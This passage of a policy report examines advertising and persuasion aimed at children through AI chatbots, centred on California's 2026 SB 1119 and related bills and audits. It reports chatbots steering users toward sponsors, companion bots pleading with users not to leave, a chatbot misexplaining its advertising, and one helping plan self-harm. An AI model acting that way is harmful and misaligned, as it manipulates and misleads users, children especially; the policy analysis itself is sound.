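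Among adolescents who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the friendly chatbot and 14% preferred the one that disclaimed feelings. The figures for parents were 53% and 29%. When adolescents who wanted neither or were unsure are included, about 60% of adolescents preferred the friendly chatbot. Adolescents also rated it higher for emotional closeness, at 3.6 out of 5 against 2.8 for the other. Those who preferred the friendly chatbot had poorer family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the other.

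The adolescents read conversations instead of having their own, and Kim and colleagues did not measure whether the friendly chatbot could persuade them to do or buy anything. The other chatbot's reminder that AI has no feelings came in a stiff, impersonal style, so the experiment cannot show that the reminder itself put them off. It does suggest that a companion chatbot's attractive qualities appeal most to adolescents with the least support elsewhere.

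The tests on models carry over to children most directly, because they involved no human participants. If a company instructs a model to favour a sponsor, there is no reason to assume that it will stop doing so when the customer is 14, though it might behave differently. Wu and colleagues found that models recommended the expensive flight 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor, but the study did not vary the customer's age. Requesting a table would work as well for a child as for an adult, but only if the child suspected that she needed it.

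The chatbot in the book experiment would probably sway teenagers too, though probably not by the same amount. It worked largely by controlling what people learned about the alternatives, and a 13-year-old usually knows less about the alternatives than an adult. Labels also did not reduce teenagers' wish to buy in the Taiwanese experiment with the Heineken post. But a teenager who already wants a particular game may be harder to steer than an adult choosing a free book, and a younger child generally needs a parent to pay.

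Disclosing the chatbot's instructions is the remedy least likely to work for young children. It helped adults by prompting them to argue back, which a child who does not yet recognise persuasive intent cannot do, and the card disclosing the instructions was a lot to read. Disclosure might help older teenagers, who often know what advertising is for but do not think of it while they are being persuaded. Nobody has tested this.

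The "one more thing" message works through curiosity and requires no understanding of advertising, so it would probably keep children talking too. The experiments are a poorer guide to how children would respond to pleading. Guilt explained none of the extra time that adults spent with the chatbot, but they had only just met it. A lonely 14-year-old who has confided in the same character every evening for months might feel guilty about leaving it, and might not resent being asked to stay.

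## California's 2026 law on chatbots and children

OpenAI's policy is not to show advertisements to teenagers. From July 2027, a California law will limit what chatbot companies may do if they decide to advertise to minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, along with 12 other bills on children's online safety (Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law is named after Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Much of it concerns self-harm, but it also regulates advertising inside chatbots and the techniques used to keep children talking or paying. It protects everyone under 18.

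The law covers companion chatbots, which a 2025 California statute defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. *Companion chatbots* (2026), a bill analysis by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, argues that general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Gemini can meet this definition. TechNet, a technology trade group, read it the same way and objected for that reason. The definition excludes customer-service bots, stand-alone voice speakers and, under certain conditions, video game bots. A game character that urges a child to buy costumes would therefore probably fall outside the law.

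### Advertising inside the chat

Section 21813 of the law permits contextual advertising to minors and forbids most other kinds. The official text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), bans cross-context behavioural advertising, which is advertising based on what a child did on other companies' services or on separately branded ones. A company also may not target a child "using personal information about the child in a conversational chat". It may show "age-appropriate contextual advertising" based on the child's age, approximate location, device, and any interest in goods or services expressed in the current session. It may not use that information to build a profile of the child, and it must label every advertisement.

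The rules would work roughly like this for the 13-year-old who asks about her skin:

| What the company does | Lawful? |
|---|---|
| Shows her a face wash advertisement because she visited a skincare shop's website | No |
| Shows her one because of what she told the chatbot last week | No |
| Shows her a labelled one after she asks where to buy face wash | Yes |
| Shows her the same one without a label | No |
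| Uses her chats to choose advertisements in its other apps | Probably not |

The law separately bars a company from selling a child's personal information gathered through the chatbot. The company may use that information only for purposes such as providing the service the child asked for, keeping users safe and obeying the law. Meta's practice of letting chats influence advertisements on its other apps would be hard to fit into that list.

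It is harder to decide what counts as an expressed interest in goods. The wording better supports requiring the girl to mention a product or shopping. If she asks only how to clear up her spots, a company could argue that her interest in her skin implies an interest in face wash. That reading would let almost any worry justify an advertisement, since products are sold for most worries.

The law does not specify where an advertisement must appear. OpenAI's labelled boxes below the answer would comply. A labelled sentence inside the answer might also comply, even in the voice of a character the child regards as a friend, which would be host-selling on American television. Labels did little to protect adults in the book experiment.

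### Recommendations the child asks for

Among other things, section 21812 requires a company to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from "facilitating advertising during chat conversation" with a child if the advertising breaks section 21813. The section exempts recommendations that a user explicitly requests. Without this exception, a chatbot might have to refuse to answer when a 16-year-old asks which calculator to buy for an exam.

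The exception probably does not let a company take money for an answer without saying so, because it applies only to that item on section 21812's list, and section 21813 separately requires a label on any advertising shown to a child. However, the law does not define advertising, so a company could argue that a requested recommendation is not an advertisement, even if a sponsor paid for the product to come first. The exception also affects who can sue, since families may sue over breaches of section 21812's list but not over breaches of section 21813 alone. If a child asks which face wash to buy and gets an answer that a sponsor secretly paid for, only a public prosecutor could clearly act.

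### Flattery, feelings and requests for money

Other items on the list deal with in-product persuasion. A company must take reasonable measures to prevent its chatbot from:

- discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting that she needs to return frequently
- claiming to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human
- asking for gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship"
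- using excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context"
- expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, or encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support

These items cover most of the replies to a goodbye that De Freitas and colleagues tested. "Please don't leave, I need you!" discourages a break and claims an emotion, and "You're leaving already?" probably discourages a break too. The items may not cover the message that kept adults talking longest, "before you go, I want to say one more thing". It claims no feelings and does not ask the user to stay, but it does delay her. A prosecutor could call that discouraging a break, and a company could reply that the chatbot was only finishing its reply.

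The clause on spending is narrow. A character plainly breaks it by telling a child that their friendship will end unless she subscribes. Admiring the new outfits in the app's shop, much as Strawberry Shortcake praised the locked baking tools, does not tie a purchase to the relationship. Such praise might count as advertising and need a label, but this is uncertain because the law does not define advertising.

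The law also restricts persuasion through default settings. For children, push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations start switched off, though a company with effective safeguards may leave memory on for those aged 16 and 17. Sessions are limited to one hour, and a child's total time on one company's chatbots to two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. California's restriction on push notifications goes further than the FTC's 2025 children's privacy rule.

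TechNet objected that such limits might suit some chatbots but not a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. The objection has some merit, because a pupil without a linked parent could not extend the limit before an exam. But judging by OpenAI's figure for average use, few teenagers would reach two hours. The limit also applies to each company separately, so a teenager could spend two hours with ChatGPT and another two with Gemini.

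The law does little to regulate promotion. A company may still advertise its chatbot to 14-year-olds on social media or through schools. The company must publish a child safety policy that explains how it complies with the law, and this policy could help a state show that an advertisement's safety claims were false.

### Ages, audits and penalties

To decide who gets these protections, a company can either determine users' ages under the Digital Age Assurance Act, a 2025 California law, or treat every user as a child. From 2027, that law lets parents set up a child's phone or computer to send apps an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The law treats a company that receives this signal as knowing the user's age bracket, even if the company ignores the signal. If the signal does not indicate the user's age bracket, the company must rely on the age determination required by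 a separate California law on children and social media.

This removes much of the incentive that COPPA's actual-knowledge test gives companies not to ask users' ages. It will still miss a 15-year-old who uses her father's laptop or who set up her own phone as an adult's. A company can avoid the advertising and design rules by banning minors, as Character.AI did in 2025 for open-ended chats, but it must still determine users' ages and explain publicly how it does so.

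Independent auditors must check compliance by the start of 2029 and every two years after that. Each company publishes only a high-level summary, but the state attorney general can obtain the full report for cause. Companies with gross revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers many specialist companion apps, including Character.AI, so the audits will concentrate on the big general-purpose companies. Yet manipulative replies to users who say goodbye are common on some companion apps.

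Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a company negligently showed one unlabelled advertisement to 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $100 million. Quebec's fines for breaking its advertising ban have been far smaller.

Private suits will matter much less for advertising. A child who suffers actual harm can sue over breaches of section 21812's list, but financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. The mother whose daughter spent $2,600 in *Tap Pet Hotel* would have met the $1,000 threshold, but a girl who bought a $12 face wash would not, and a thousand such girls could not combine their claims to reach it. Quebec's class action over Happy Meals could not have gone ahead under a rule like that.

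### How the bill changed

SB 1119 began after Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in October 2025. That bill would have barred companion chatbots for children if the chatbots could foreseeably do certain harmful things, and he thought it might amount to a total ban for minors. Its sponsor, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. Other child safety groups objected to letting a chatbot company help write its own rules, and the two halted the effort. SB 1119 then built on their framework through the legislature.

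Early versions of the bill were much stricter about advertising. The March text banned all advertising targeted at a child, "including through product placement in conversational chats" (California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, *Companion chatbots*, 2026). An April amendment limited the ban to targeting "using data about the child" (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Companion chatbots*, 2026). A separate clause requiring companies to stop their chatbots from advertising products during conversations was still in the bill when an Assembly committee considered it on 1 July. By the final votes on 31 August, the bill allowed contextual advertising.

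| Subject | Earlier versions, April to July | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Product advertising in chats | Banned | Allowed if contextual and labelled |
| Push notifications | Off at night and in school hours by default | Off by default |
| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" responses | No excessive praise "disproportionate to the context" |
| Claims about feelings | No claim to be sentient, conscious or human | Adds "capable of emotion" |
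| Romance and emotional reliance | No specific ban | Measures required against both |
| Audits | Every year | Every two years, with smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
| Punitive damages | Available | Removed |

Lawmakers thus loosened the bill's limits on in-product advertising while tightening those on in-product persuasion. Legal doubts do not seem to explain the advertising change, because the Senate Judiciary Committee had concluded that even the ban on product advertising in chats was probably constitutional. The committee reasoned that an advertisement in a conversation feels like a friend's recommendation, and asked readers to imagine "learning your best friend got paid" to suggest a restaurant. That reasoning applies equally to contextual advertisements, which are also paid for.

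Children's groups got much of what they wanted on persuasion. In April, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego opposed the bill because it did not stop companies from emotionally manipulating children into coming back. By June the institute was offering to support the bill if lawmakers amended it, and the July analysis suggested a clearer ban on simulated intimacy. Lawmakers then added the items on romance, special understanding and emotional reliance. The bill's supporters included the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which called the use of children's intimate chats for advertising "the ultimate commodification of intimacy", as well as Common Sense Media, the Los Angeles school district and Mothers Against Media Addiction.

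Industry groups also got changes to the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter on behalf of a business coalition, opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it but called it "an important step in the right direction". The coalition complained that the bill barred any unauthorised use of a child's data but did not authorise any uses; the signed law lists permitted purposes. TechNet complained that two sets of duties towards minors would overlap, and lawmakers repealed the older set.

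The bill passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. OpenAI supported the bill by the time Newsom signed it. The permission for contextual advertising places no burden on OpenAI now and keeps open a market that the July version would have closed.

### Other states, toys and federal proposals

Washington's statute, which bars chatbots from feigning loneliness, guilt or distress when a minor says goodbye, takes effect six months before California's main duties. California's list of tactics is longer and includes flattery and requests for money. Washington's wording fits the moment of goodbye better, but a message that uses curiosity to keep a minor talking may fall outside both laws.

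New York's 2026 bill, S. 9051, builds on the text that Newsom vetoed. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2026) compares the bill's enforcement rules with California's. If a chatbot encouraged a child to harm herself and she did, a New York court would presume that the chatbot caused the injury unless the company proved otherwise. The company could not use its terms of service to escape liability. Campaigners asked California to copy these rules, but the committee's staff thought the presumption might appear to favour one side, and the signed law omits it. The presumption concerns self-harm, so it would not have helped with advertising.

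Padilla also proposed SB 867, which would ban making or selling toys with companion chatbots in California until 2031. The Assembly passed the bill with amendments on 31 August and returned it to the Senate to consider them (California Senate, 2026). A ban suits toys better than it suits chatbots in general because toys are plainly bought for children, so nobody has to determine users' ages.

A bill in Congress, the Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199), includes provisions on advertising. A federal law could protect children in states that have not passed their own.

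In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would treat undisclosed steering of AI outputs as deception. A policy statement explains how the agency reads existing law and creates no new rule. The reasoning fits paid answers well, since a user who asks for the best face wash reasonably expects that no sponsor bought the answer, and payment would affect whether she trusts it. Because the statement relies on deception, the 1980 limit on unfairness rules for children's advertising would not block it. It would also protect adults. But a company could comply by disclosing the steering, and people often overlook or ignore disclosures.

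### Money, privacy and free speech

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes bans on targeted advertising. It argues that targeted ads fund free online services and show people things they are more likely to want. The funding argument has some support, since creators made fewer children's videos after the YouTube settlement. But California's law is milder than an advertising ban, and a chatbot can show relevant ads with little tracking because the user has just typed what she wants. The relevance argument is weaker for children, because closely matched ads are also harder for them to resist.

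Age checks raise a privacy objection because a company cannot identify children without sorting adults too. The device signal keeps the loss of privacy fairly small by sending an age bracket but no name or birthday. Even the industry coalition welcomed it as better than a new system for estimating ages. Users lose more privacy when the signal is missing and a company needs other evidence. If a company instead treated everyone as a child, adults would face a two-hour limit that the company could lift only if it actually knew they were adults, so most large companies will check ages.

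The free-speech objection is the most serious, though its strength depends on the provision. Truthful commercial advertising gets moderate protection under the *Central Hudson* test, and the Senate Judiciary Committee thought the state's interest in protecting children would satisfy that test. Mandatory labels face an easier test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which generally lets a state require factual, uncontroversial statements that keep consumers from being misled.

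Flattery and emotional talk are not obviously commercial, so companies can cite *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that games are speech, that minors have free-speech rights, and that a state may not restrict speech to them merely because it considers the content harmful. California's studies had shown at most a correlation between violent games and aggression. The evidence on chatbots and minors is also incomplete, because the experiments on goodbyes tested adults.

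The state's best reply is that a chatbot's output may not count as anyone's speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a social media company's choices about which posts to show, even when software carries them out. Justice Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that this protection might weaken when an AI system makes the choice with little human direction. The Assembly privacy committee's staff used this to argue that the state can restrict an AI system that operates on its own. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit against Character.AI proceed despite the company's free-speech defence, but the parties settled before a higher court could rule.

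This reply is weakest for marketing. When a company instructs its chatbot to praise a sponsor, people have chosen what the chatbot will say, so the output looks much more like the company's own speech. But that choice is also commercial, so the *Central Hudson* test, which is easier for the state to meet, could apply again. The flattery clause is more vulnerable to challenge. When a chatbot lavishes praise on a child's drawing, no employee chose the words, but the company did choose how warm its chatbot would be. A court would also have to decide how much praise is too much. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, raised the same objection to the earlier ban on sycophancy, and courts have already blocked parts of another California children's law partly for vagueness. If a court struck down the flattery clause, the advertising rules could remain in force because the law's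 provisions are severable.

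## Which approaches fit AI products

Regulators wrote the older rules for television schedules, shops and app stores. The table lists what helped or hindered each approach in those settings, and how it would apply to the three kinds of selling that children encounter through AI products.

| Approach | What made it work or fail | Promotion | In-product advertising | In-product persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
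| Outright ban | Quebec's ban reduced advertising on French-language children's channels, but other channels leaked in. The FTC could not separate young viewers from older ones. | Could cover chatbot advertisements aimed at children, but not those aimed at parents | Simple if the company knows the user's age | Does not cover it, unless the ban is on the product itself |
| Time limit | Stations already logged every commercial, so checking was easy. Nothing limited the hours children watched. | Works only where advertising has a schedule | Would have to become a cap on advertisements per conversation | Shortens the conversation without changing what the chatbot says |
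| Separation and host-selling rule | Separators rarely helped young children. Keeping a character's commercials out of its own show probably did. | Keeps a cartoon character from promoting a chatbot during its show | Keeps paid content out of the reply | Hard to apply, because the character is the product |
| Disclosure | More people recognised the advertising, but few wanted the product less | Helps if influencers use the labels | Suits a separate box better than a paid sentence | Has little to add, since a plea to stay has no sponsor |
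| Audience test | Popular family shows escaped because so many adults watched them | Works on children's channels | A general chatbot has too many adult users | The same problem |
| Limit on data use | Officials did not have to judge content, but influencers' posts fell outside the rule | Limits targeting of known minors | Stops advertising based on old chats, but usually not on the current question | Switching off memory helps, but a plea needs no data |
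| Purchase consent and refunds | Card statements showed the loss. Protection ended once a parent knowingly paid. | No effect | Covers purchases made inside the chat | Stops the charge but not the asking |
| Industry code | Quick to adapt, but lenient and without fines | Covers children under 13 | Could require separation immediately | CARU has only given advice |

### Advertising the product itself

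Rules on promotion need the least adaptation, because advertisements for AI products still reach people as videos, web pages and packaging that a regulator can inspect. The FTC compared what the ballerina doll did in its commercial with what it did at home, and could do the same with an AI toy. The Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) complained to the agency that sellers of AI toys make "bold, and unproven, claims", such as that a toy provides "academic tutoring" or is "a safe, gentle friend". A regulator can ask for evidence that children learn more with the toy. Friendship is harder to measure, but a toy bear that discusses sexual topics is clearly not safe.

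Influencers can also leave the advertising label off videos about chatbots just as easily as off videos about other products. Solarova and colleagues cite an EU finding that only 20% of influencers systematically disclose commercial content. American food companies pledge not to advertise in elementary schools, but an AI company would find that pledge harder to define, because a lesson on how chatbots work usually has to use some company's chatbot.

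### Checking replies that outsiders never see

Anyone with a television could watch the commercials that children saw, and stations kept a log of them. A chatbot writes a new reply for each user, so a paid recommendation may appear in only one conversation, and a 12-year-old who doesn't notice it won't complain.

Test accounts can replace some of the monitoring. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) proposes a way to check compliance with Europe's ban on profiling minors for advertising. Auditors create two sets of accounts with the same spread of interests, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25. If the minors' accounts do not receive significantly fewer personalised advertisements, the auditors conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

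That conclusion is premature, since a small audit can easily miss a real difference. The method also lets auditors compare either the number of personalised advertisements or their share of the total, and the two can give conflicting results. In the TikTok audit, 3 of the teenage gaming account's 7 formal advertisements matched its interest, compared with 49 of the paired adult account's 208. The teenage account saw far fewer matching advertisements, which suggests protection, but they made up a larger share of its total (43% against 24%), which suggests the opposite.

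Auditors also cannot conclude much from an account that sees no advertisements. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* reports that OpenAI's test initially included only some eligible adults. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT gave the reporter a wrong explanation, so auditors cannot rely on a chatbot to explain how its advertising works.

Paid influence on the answer itself is harder to test, because outsiders cannot see what the chatbot would have answered without the payment. Qiu and Mei note that software can detect advertising text inserted into a reply, but that does not help when the reply leaves out a rival product.

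If a chatbot names a brand in 10% of conversations when the brand hasn't paid and 30% when it has, an auditor would need about 60 conversations of each kind to detect the difference by the usual statistical conventions. If payment raised the rate only to 12%, the auditor would need nearly 4,000 of each. Test accounts could produce that many, but only the company can run the same model without the sponsor's instructions.

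Auditors with inside access could make that comparison. *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a report for the campaign group Center for Digital Democracy, calls for independent audits of commercial influence on models and for companies to disclose what their systems are built to maximise, such as time spent or purchases. The annual audits that the DSA requires of the largest platforms are a weak model because, as Solarova and colleagues note, they rely mostly on methods from financial reporting and IT controls. California's audits, due every two years, may also fall behind products that change every few months.

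An advertising log would be the closest substitute for a station's records. A company could record each advertisement, its sponsor, the reason the system chose it, the age bracket of the account and any instructions to the model about sponsors. TikTok already runs a public library of this kind to comply with the DSA. But the library includes influencers' posts only if the creators switched on the disclosure setting, so it omits undisclosed promotions, which most need checking.

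A log can record advertisements and instructions without including children's conversations. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) objects to the CHATBOT Act, a bill in Congress, partly because it would make companies collect records of children's chats. Many young people ask chatbots about health, sexuality or relationships because they want privacy, and leaving conversations out of the log avoids most of that problem. Regulators could check the log with test accounts. If an advertisement shown to a test account were missing from the log, they would know the record was false.

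Some advertising may not pass through the company. AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, can call outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and some tools return advertisements with their results. The model then determines whether the user sees the advertisement and its label. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef and Montazer, 2026) found advertisements on only 0.57% of 101,363 public tool servers, so this route is still small. But only 9.3% of the advertisements had an explicit sponsored label, so the model usually has no label to pass on. The paper proposes a standard mark for every paid item in a tool's results.

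### When the character is also the seller

A television station can comply with the host-selling rule by moving a commercial, such as one for a Donald Duck videotape, to another show, but a companion chatbot has no other show to move the advertisement to.

The rule still fits when the character sells another company's product, because the company running the character can put the advertisement in a box outside the conversation and forbid the character to mention it. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) makes a legal argument for a firm line between commercial and non-commercial conversation. He argues that somebody confiding in a companion reasonably believes the exchange is personal, so undisclosed promotion exploits that belief and should be prohibited. For children, the prohibition should probably cover disclosed promotion too, since the commercials in Kunkel's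 experiment were not hidden and still worked better on 7- and 8-year-olds when they featured the same characters as the surrounding program.

The rule is much weaker when the character sells more access to itself. Figueroa mentions a married man who spent $10,000 in an app on a virtual girlfriend. Moving the sales pitch to another screen would not have removed the attachment that made him want to buy.

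A regulator could ban characters from asking children for money or mentioning paid plans, and leave such offers to the app's menu. Auditors could check compliance by searching replies for prices, gifts and upgrades. California's test is harder to apply because it depends on whether the character framed the spending as necessary to the relationship. But the simpler rule would not cover a free version that the company had made worse on purpose. For example, the character might forget the child's name every evening unless somebody subscribes, which would be the equivalent of Strawberry Shortcake's wooden knife.

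Fairplay, an advocacy group, warns in its *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) that companies could use what a child tells a toy to market products through the toy itself. Public Citizen's *Model State Law Protecting Young Children from Chatbot Toys* would ban the sale of toys that contain a companion chatbot and are mainly for children aged 13 or younger. A ban avoids having to decide what these toys may say, but it would also remove any harmless ones from the market.

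### Age prediction and the audience problem

The FTC's staff gave up on restricting television advertising to children in 1981 because a programme reaches adults and children at once. A chatbot company can treat each account differently, so protecting children need not restrict adults. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an account that moves to the teenage version stays active.

Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, 10 million of which belong to minors, and its age predictor identifies 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. One million minors would still see advertisements, and 4.5 million adults would be placed in the teenage version, where they would make up a third of the accounts. Even a mediocre age predictor would do much better than the 20% audience threshold that the FTC's staff considered.

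Age detection makes new kinds of errors, though, and companies correct only some of them. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*, adults placed in the teenage version can prove their age, in some cases with an official ID or a selfie video. Adults who want the full service have a reason to do this, but a 12-year-old mistaken for a 20-year-old has no reason to correct the error, and the company may never learn of it. Shared devices cause another kind of error. Kopp points out that Amazon's shopping assistant answers a four-year-old on the family's smart speaker the same way it answers an adult.

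Kopp would require a company whose system reached minors in disproportionate numbers to show that it had taken adequate steps to prevent prohibited practices, regardless of what it knew about each user. But whether the numbers are disproportionate still depends on children's share of the audience. If children aged 4 to 15 were 16% of the population and 8% of a chatbot's users, the chatbot would score 50 on Ofcom's index, far below the cut-off of 120, even if those children numbered in the millions.

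Her other proposal is to cover every service that minors are likely to use. This needs no such arithmetic, and a federal appeals court held in March 2026 that defining a law's coverage this way does not by itself make the law a restriction on speech. But the proposal would cover nearly every general chatbot, so companies would still have to choose between sorting users by age and giving adults the same protections as minors.

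### Where selling would move after an advertising ban

A law that banned all advertising to minors inside chatbots would also give ad-funded companies less reason to prolong a child's conversation, even if it did not regulate how chatbots keep children talking, because the companies would earn nothing directly from the extra time.

A company that sells subscriptions would still have a reason to make minors attached to its product. If it could no longer show a 14-year-old advertisements, it might try harder to make her attached enough to ask for the paid plan. Companies also profit when habits last into adulthood. OpenAI shows teenagers no advertisements now, but a user on the free plan can start to see them at 18. The first place to look for displaced marketing is therefore persuasion inside the product, such as the "one more thing" message and the request for an upgrade.

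Some advertising would move to the company's other apps, where it could still use data from a child's chats unless the law restricted that too. Kopp proposes a flat ban on moving targeting data into or out of a chatbot's conversations with minors, even with parental consent.

A company could also earn a commission on sales. Kopp describes systems from OpenAI and Google that let people buy products without leaving the chat, and cites a forecast that AI platforms would handle more than $20 billion of American retail spending in 2026. If nobody pays for a recommendation and the company only takes a share of each purchase, a narrow definition of advertising may not cover the recommendation. TikTok's influencers fall outside the DSA's ban for a similar reason.

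Brands can influence a chatbot's answers without paying the company that runs it. Qiu and Mei cite research in which adding quotations, citations and statistics to web pages made them up to about 40% more visible in AI answers. In another experiment, manipulated web pages made a camera 2.5 times as likely to be recommended. This can affect even assistants that sell no advertising. Because there is no advertising contract to forbid, the remedy is better security and closer checking of sources.

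Banning only behavioural advertising would push money into contextual advertising, which has also changed. In May 2025 YouTube announced a feature that uses AI to place advertisements at the most engaging or emotional moments in a video, without needing a profile of the viewer. A chatbot could similarly time advertisements to a child's mood, though mood is not among the signals that California's law lets companies use.

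### A 12-year-old asks about skateboards

A 12-year-old boy asks a general chatbot which skateboard a beginner should buy. He is below the usual minimum age of 13, so he has probably given a false birthday or not signed in. Three things might happen:

- A labelled advertisement for a skate shop appears below the answer, chosen only from his question.
- The answer itself recommends a $120 board because its maker has paid, and adds that cheaper boards crack. There is no label.
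- Ace, a skateboarding character in the same app, starts teaching him a trick, then says that the lessons can go on only if he buys the paid plan.

| Approach | Labelled advertisement | Sponsored recommendation | Ace's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Covers it, if the ban depends on the user's age | Covers it, if somebody finds out | Only if the company's own offers count as advertising |
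| Time limit | Allows it | Has nothing to measure | Might end the chat first |
| Separation and host-selling rule | Allows it | Forbids it | Forbids it only if the rule covers a character selling its own app |
| Disclosure | Allows it | Requires a label | Adds little, because the request is obvious |
| Audience test | Does not apply, with so many adult users | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Limit on data use | Allows it, except where the law requires parental consent | Does not cover the payment | Does not cover it |
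| Purchase consent and refunds | Does not cover it, because the shop takes the money | Applies only if he buys in the chat | Stops the charge, unless a parent agrees |
| Industry code | Allows it, if he can recognise it | Breaks the code, but there is no fine | May break the code, but there is no fine |

Only an outright ban would stop the labelled advertisement, and even Quebec's might not. Skateboards appeal to children, but a plain advertisement in a service full of adults might pass Quebec's three-factor test. In Congress, the Youth AI Privacy Act would forbid the advertisement, but according to Kopp the CHATBOT Act would not, because its ban excludes marketing that responds to the user's latest message. The labelled advertisement is the least troubling of the three cases, since the boy asked about buying a skateboard and can probably see that the box is an advertisement. Kopp wants to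 ban such advertisements too, but concedes that a ban on truthful, untargeted messages would be the easiest part of her plan to challenge in court.

Several approaches would cover the sponsored recommendation, but almost nobody would notice that it was sponsored. The boy doesn't know that the maker paid, and his parents see only a reasonable-sounding answer. Requiring a label would help a regulator more than the boy, because a missing label would be evidence of a violation. A price comparison, one of the remedies that Maier and colleagues suggest, would suit skateboards well, but the boy would need a reason to look for one.

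Ace's request is easy to notice but hard to fit into the older categories because no outside advertiser is involved. Under California's law, the company could argue that Ace had made the lessons, not the friendship, conditional on payment. Consent rules would stop the boy from spending on his father's stored card, but Ace could still tell him to ask his father every evening.

His false birthday matters for all three, because a company that believes he is 20 will not apply a ban on advertising to minors, limits on children's data or any other rule that depends on his age. A rule that keeps paid content out of answers or requires the cardholder's consent would still protect him if it applied to everybody. Adults would lose little from such rules. They might welcome them, since most people in the book experiment did not notice that the chatbot was steering them.

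### The case against the comparison

Protzmann argues that many of the new state chatbot bills reflect long-standing principles of children's advertising, such as transparency and limits on manipulative tactics, so companies may need to adapt the compliance methods they already use for that advertising. Her employer has an interest in this conclusion because it runs CARU and hopes to advise AI companies, but the Washington statute's rules on feigned loneliness and guilt support the conclusion.

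Kopp thinks the comparison does not go far enough. Existing law was designed for separate, recognisable advertisements, while a chatbot can build a relationship with a child, learn what works and bring up a product in conversation. She would ban systems from inferring a child's emotions for commercial purposes or optimising for how easily children can be persuaded. The ban on inferring emotions seems workable, but the ban on optimising for persuasion would be hard to define, since nearly every advertising system learns from what people click.

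ITIF is the clearest opponent, though it mostly attacks comparisons with social media, alcohol and cigarettes. It argues that cigarettes harm every child who smokes them, while chatbots vary and many are useful. This is a good argument against treating chatbots like tobacco, but a weaker one against drawing on the history of children's advertising, which mostly concerned toys and cereal that parents could lawfully give their children. ITIF also borrows from advertising law, since it wants chatbots to disclose paid content as search engines and influencers must.

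ITIF's strongest point is that chatbots can teach and help. A pupil shut out of a chatbot before an exam may lose a tutor, which is a much greater loss than missing a toy commercial. ITIF cites a study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental health advice, and some of them may have had nobody else to ask. This is a reason to prefer rules that remove the selling from chatbots over rules that bar minors from using them. It does not justify a character that pleads with pupils to stay, since a chatbot can explain algebra without doing that.

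ITIF also defends agreeable chatbots by citing research that users prefer them, even when the chatbots give bad advice. That preference is a weak argument for marketing them to minors, just as children's preference for sugared cereal was a weak argument for advertising it to them.

The argument that advertising pays for free access is weaker for minors than for adults. ITIF warns that banning targeted advertising would hurt lower-income households most, because they depend on free services. But OpenAI already offers teenagers a free service without advertisements, so a ban for minors would cost it no current revenue. Adults' subscriptions and the advertisements shown to adults help pay for that service. A ban would be much harder on a smaller company whose users are mostly teenagers.

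The most serious objection is that many of the harms in dispute are not commercial. Fair Observer's *Kids' AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms* (2026), an opinion article, cites a test in which Meta's chatbot helped to plan self-harm. No host-selling rule or label would have prevented that. The article still argues that the root cause is commercial, because companies want users' time and the data that comes with it. That motive may explain why a chatbot prolongs a conversation, but it does not explain a dangerous answer to a single question, which a chatbot with no commercial purpose could also give. Figueroa, who wants strict limits on advertising by AI companions, concedes that such advertising looks marginal beside cases of suicide and mental illness.

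The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds little scientific support so far for a general causal link between emotional harm and design features such as flattery or prolonging conversations, though a growing number of studies find a correlation. Limits on flattery or session length depend on that link, so they would face the objection raised against the FTC's sugar proposals, that the agency could not show commercials changed what children ate. Rules against hidden payments or unauthorised charges avoid this objection because the deception or the lost money is itself the injury.
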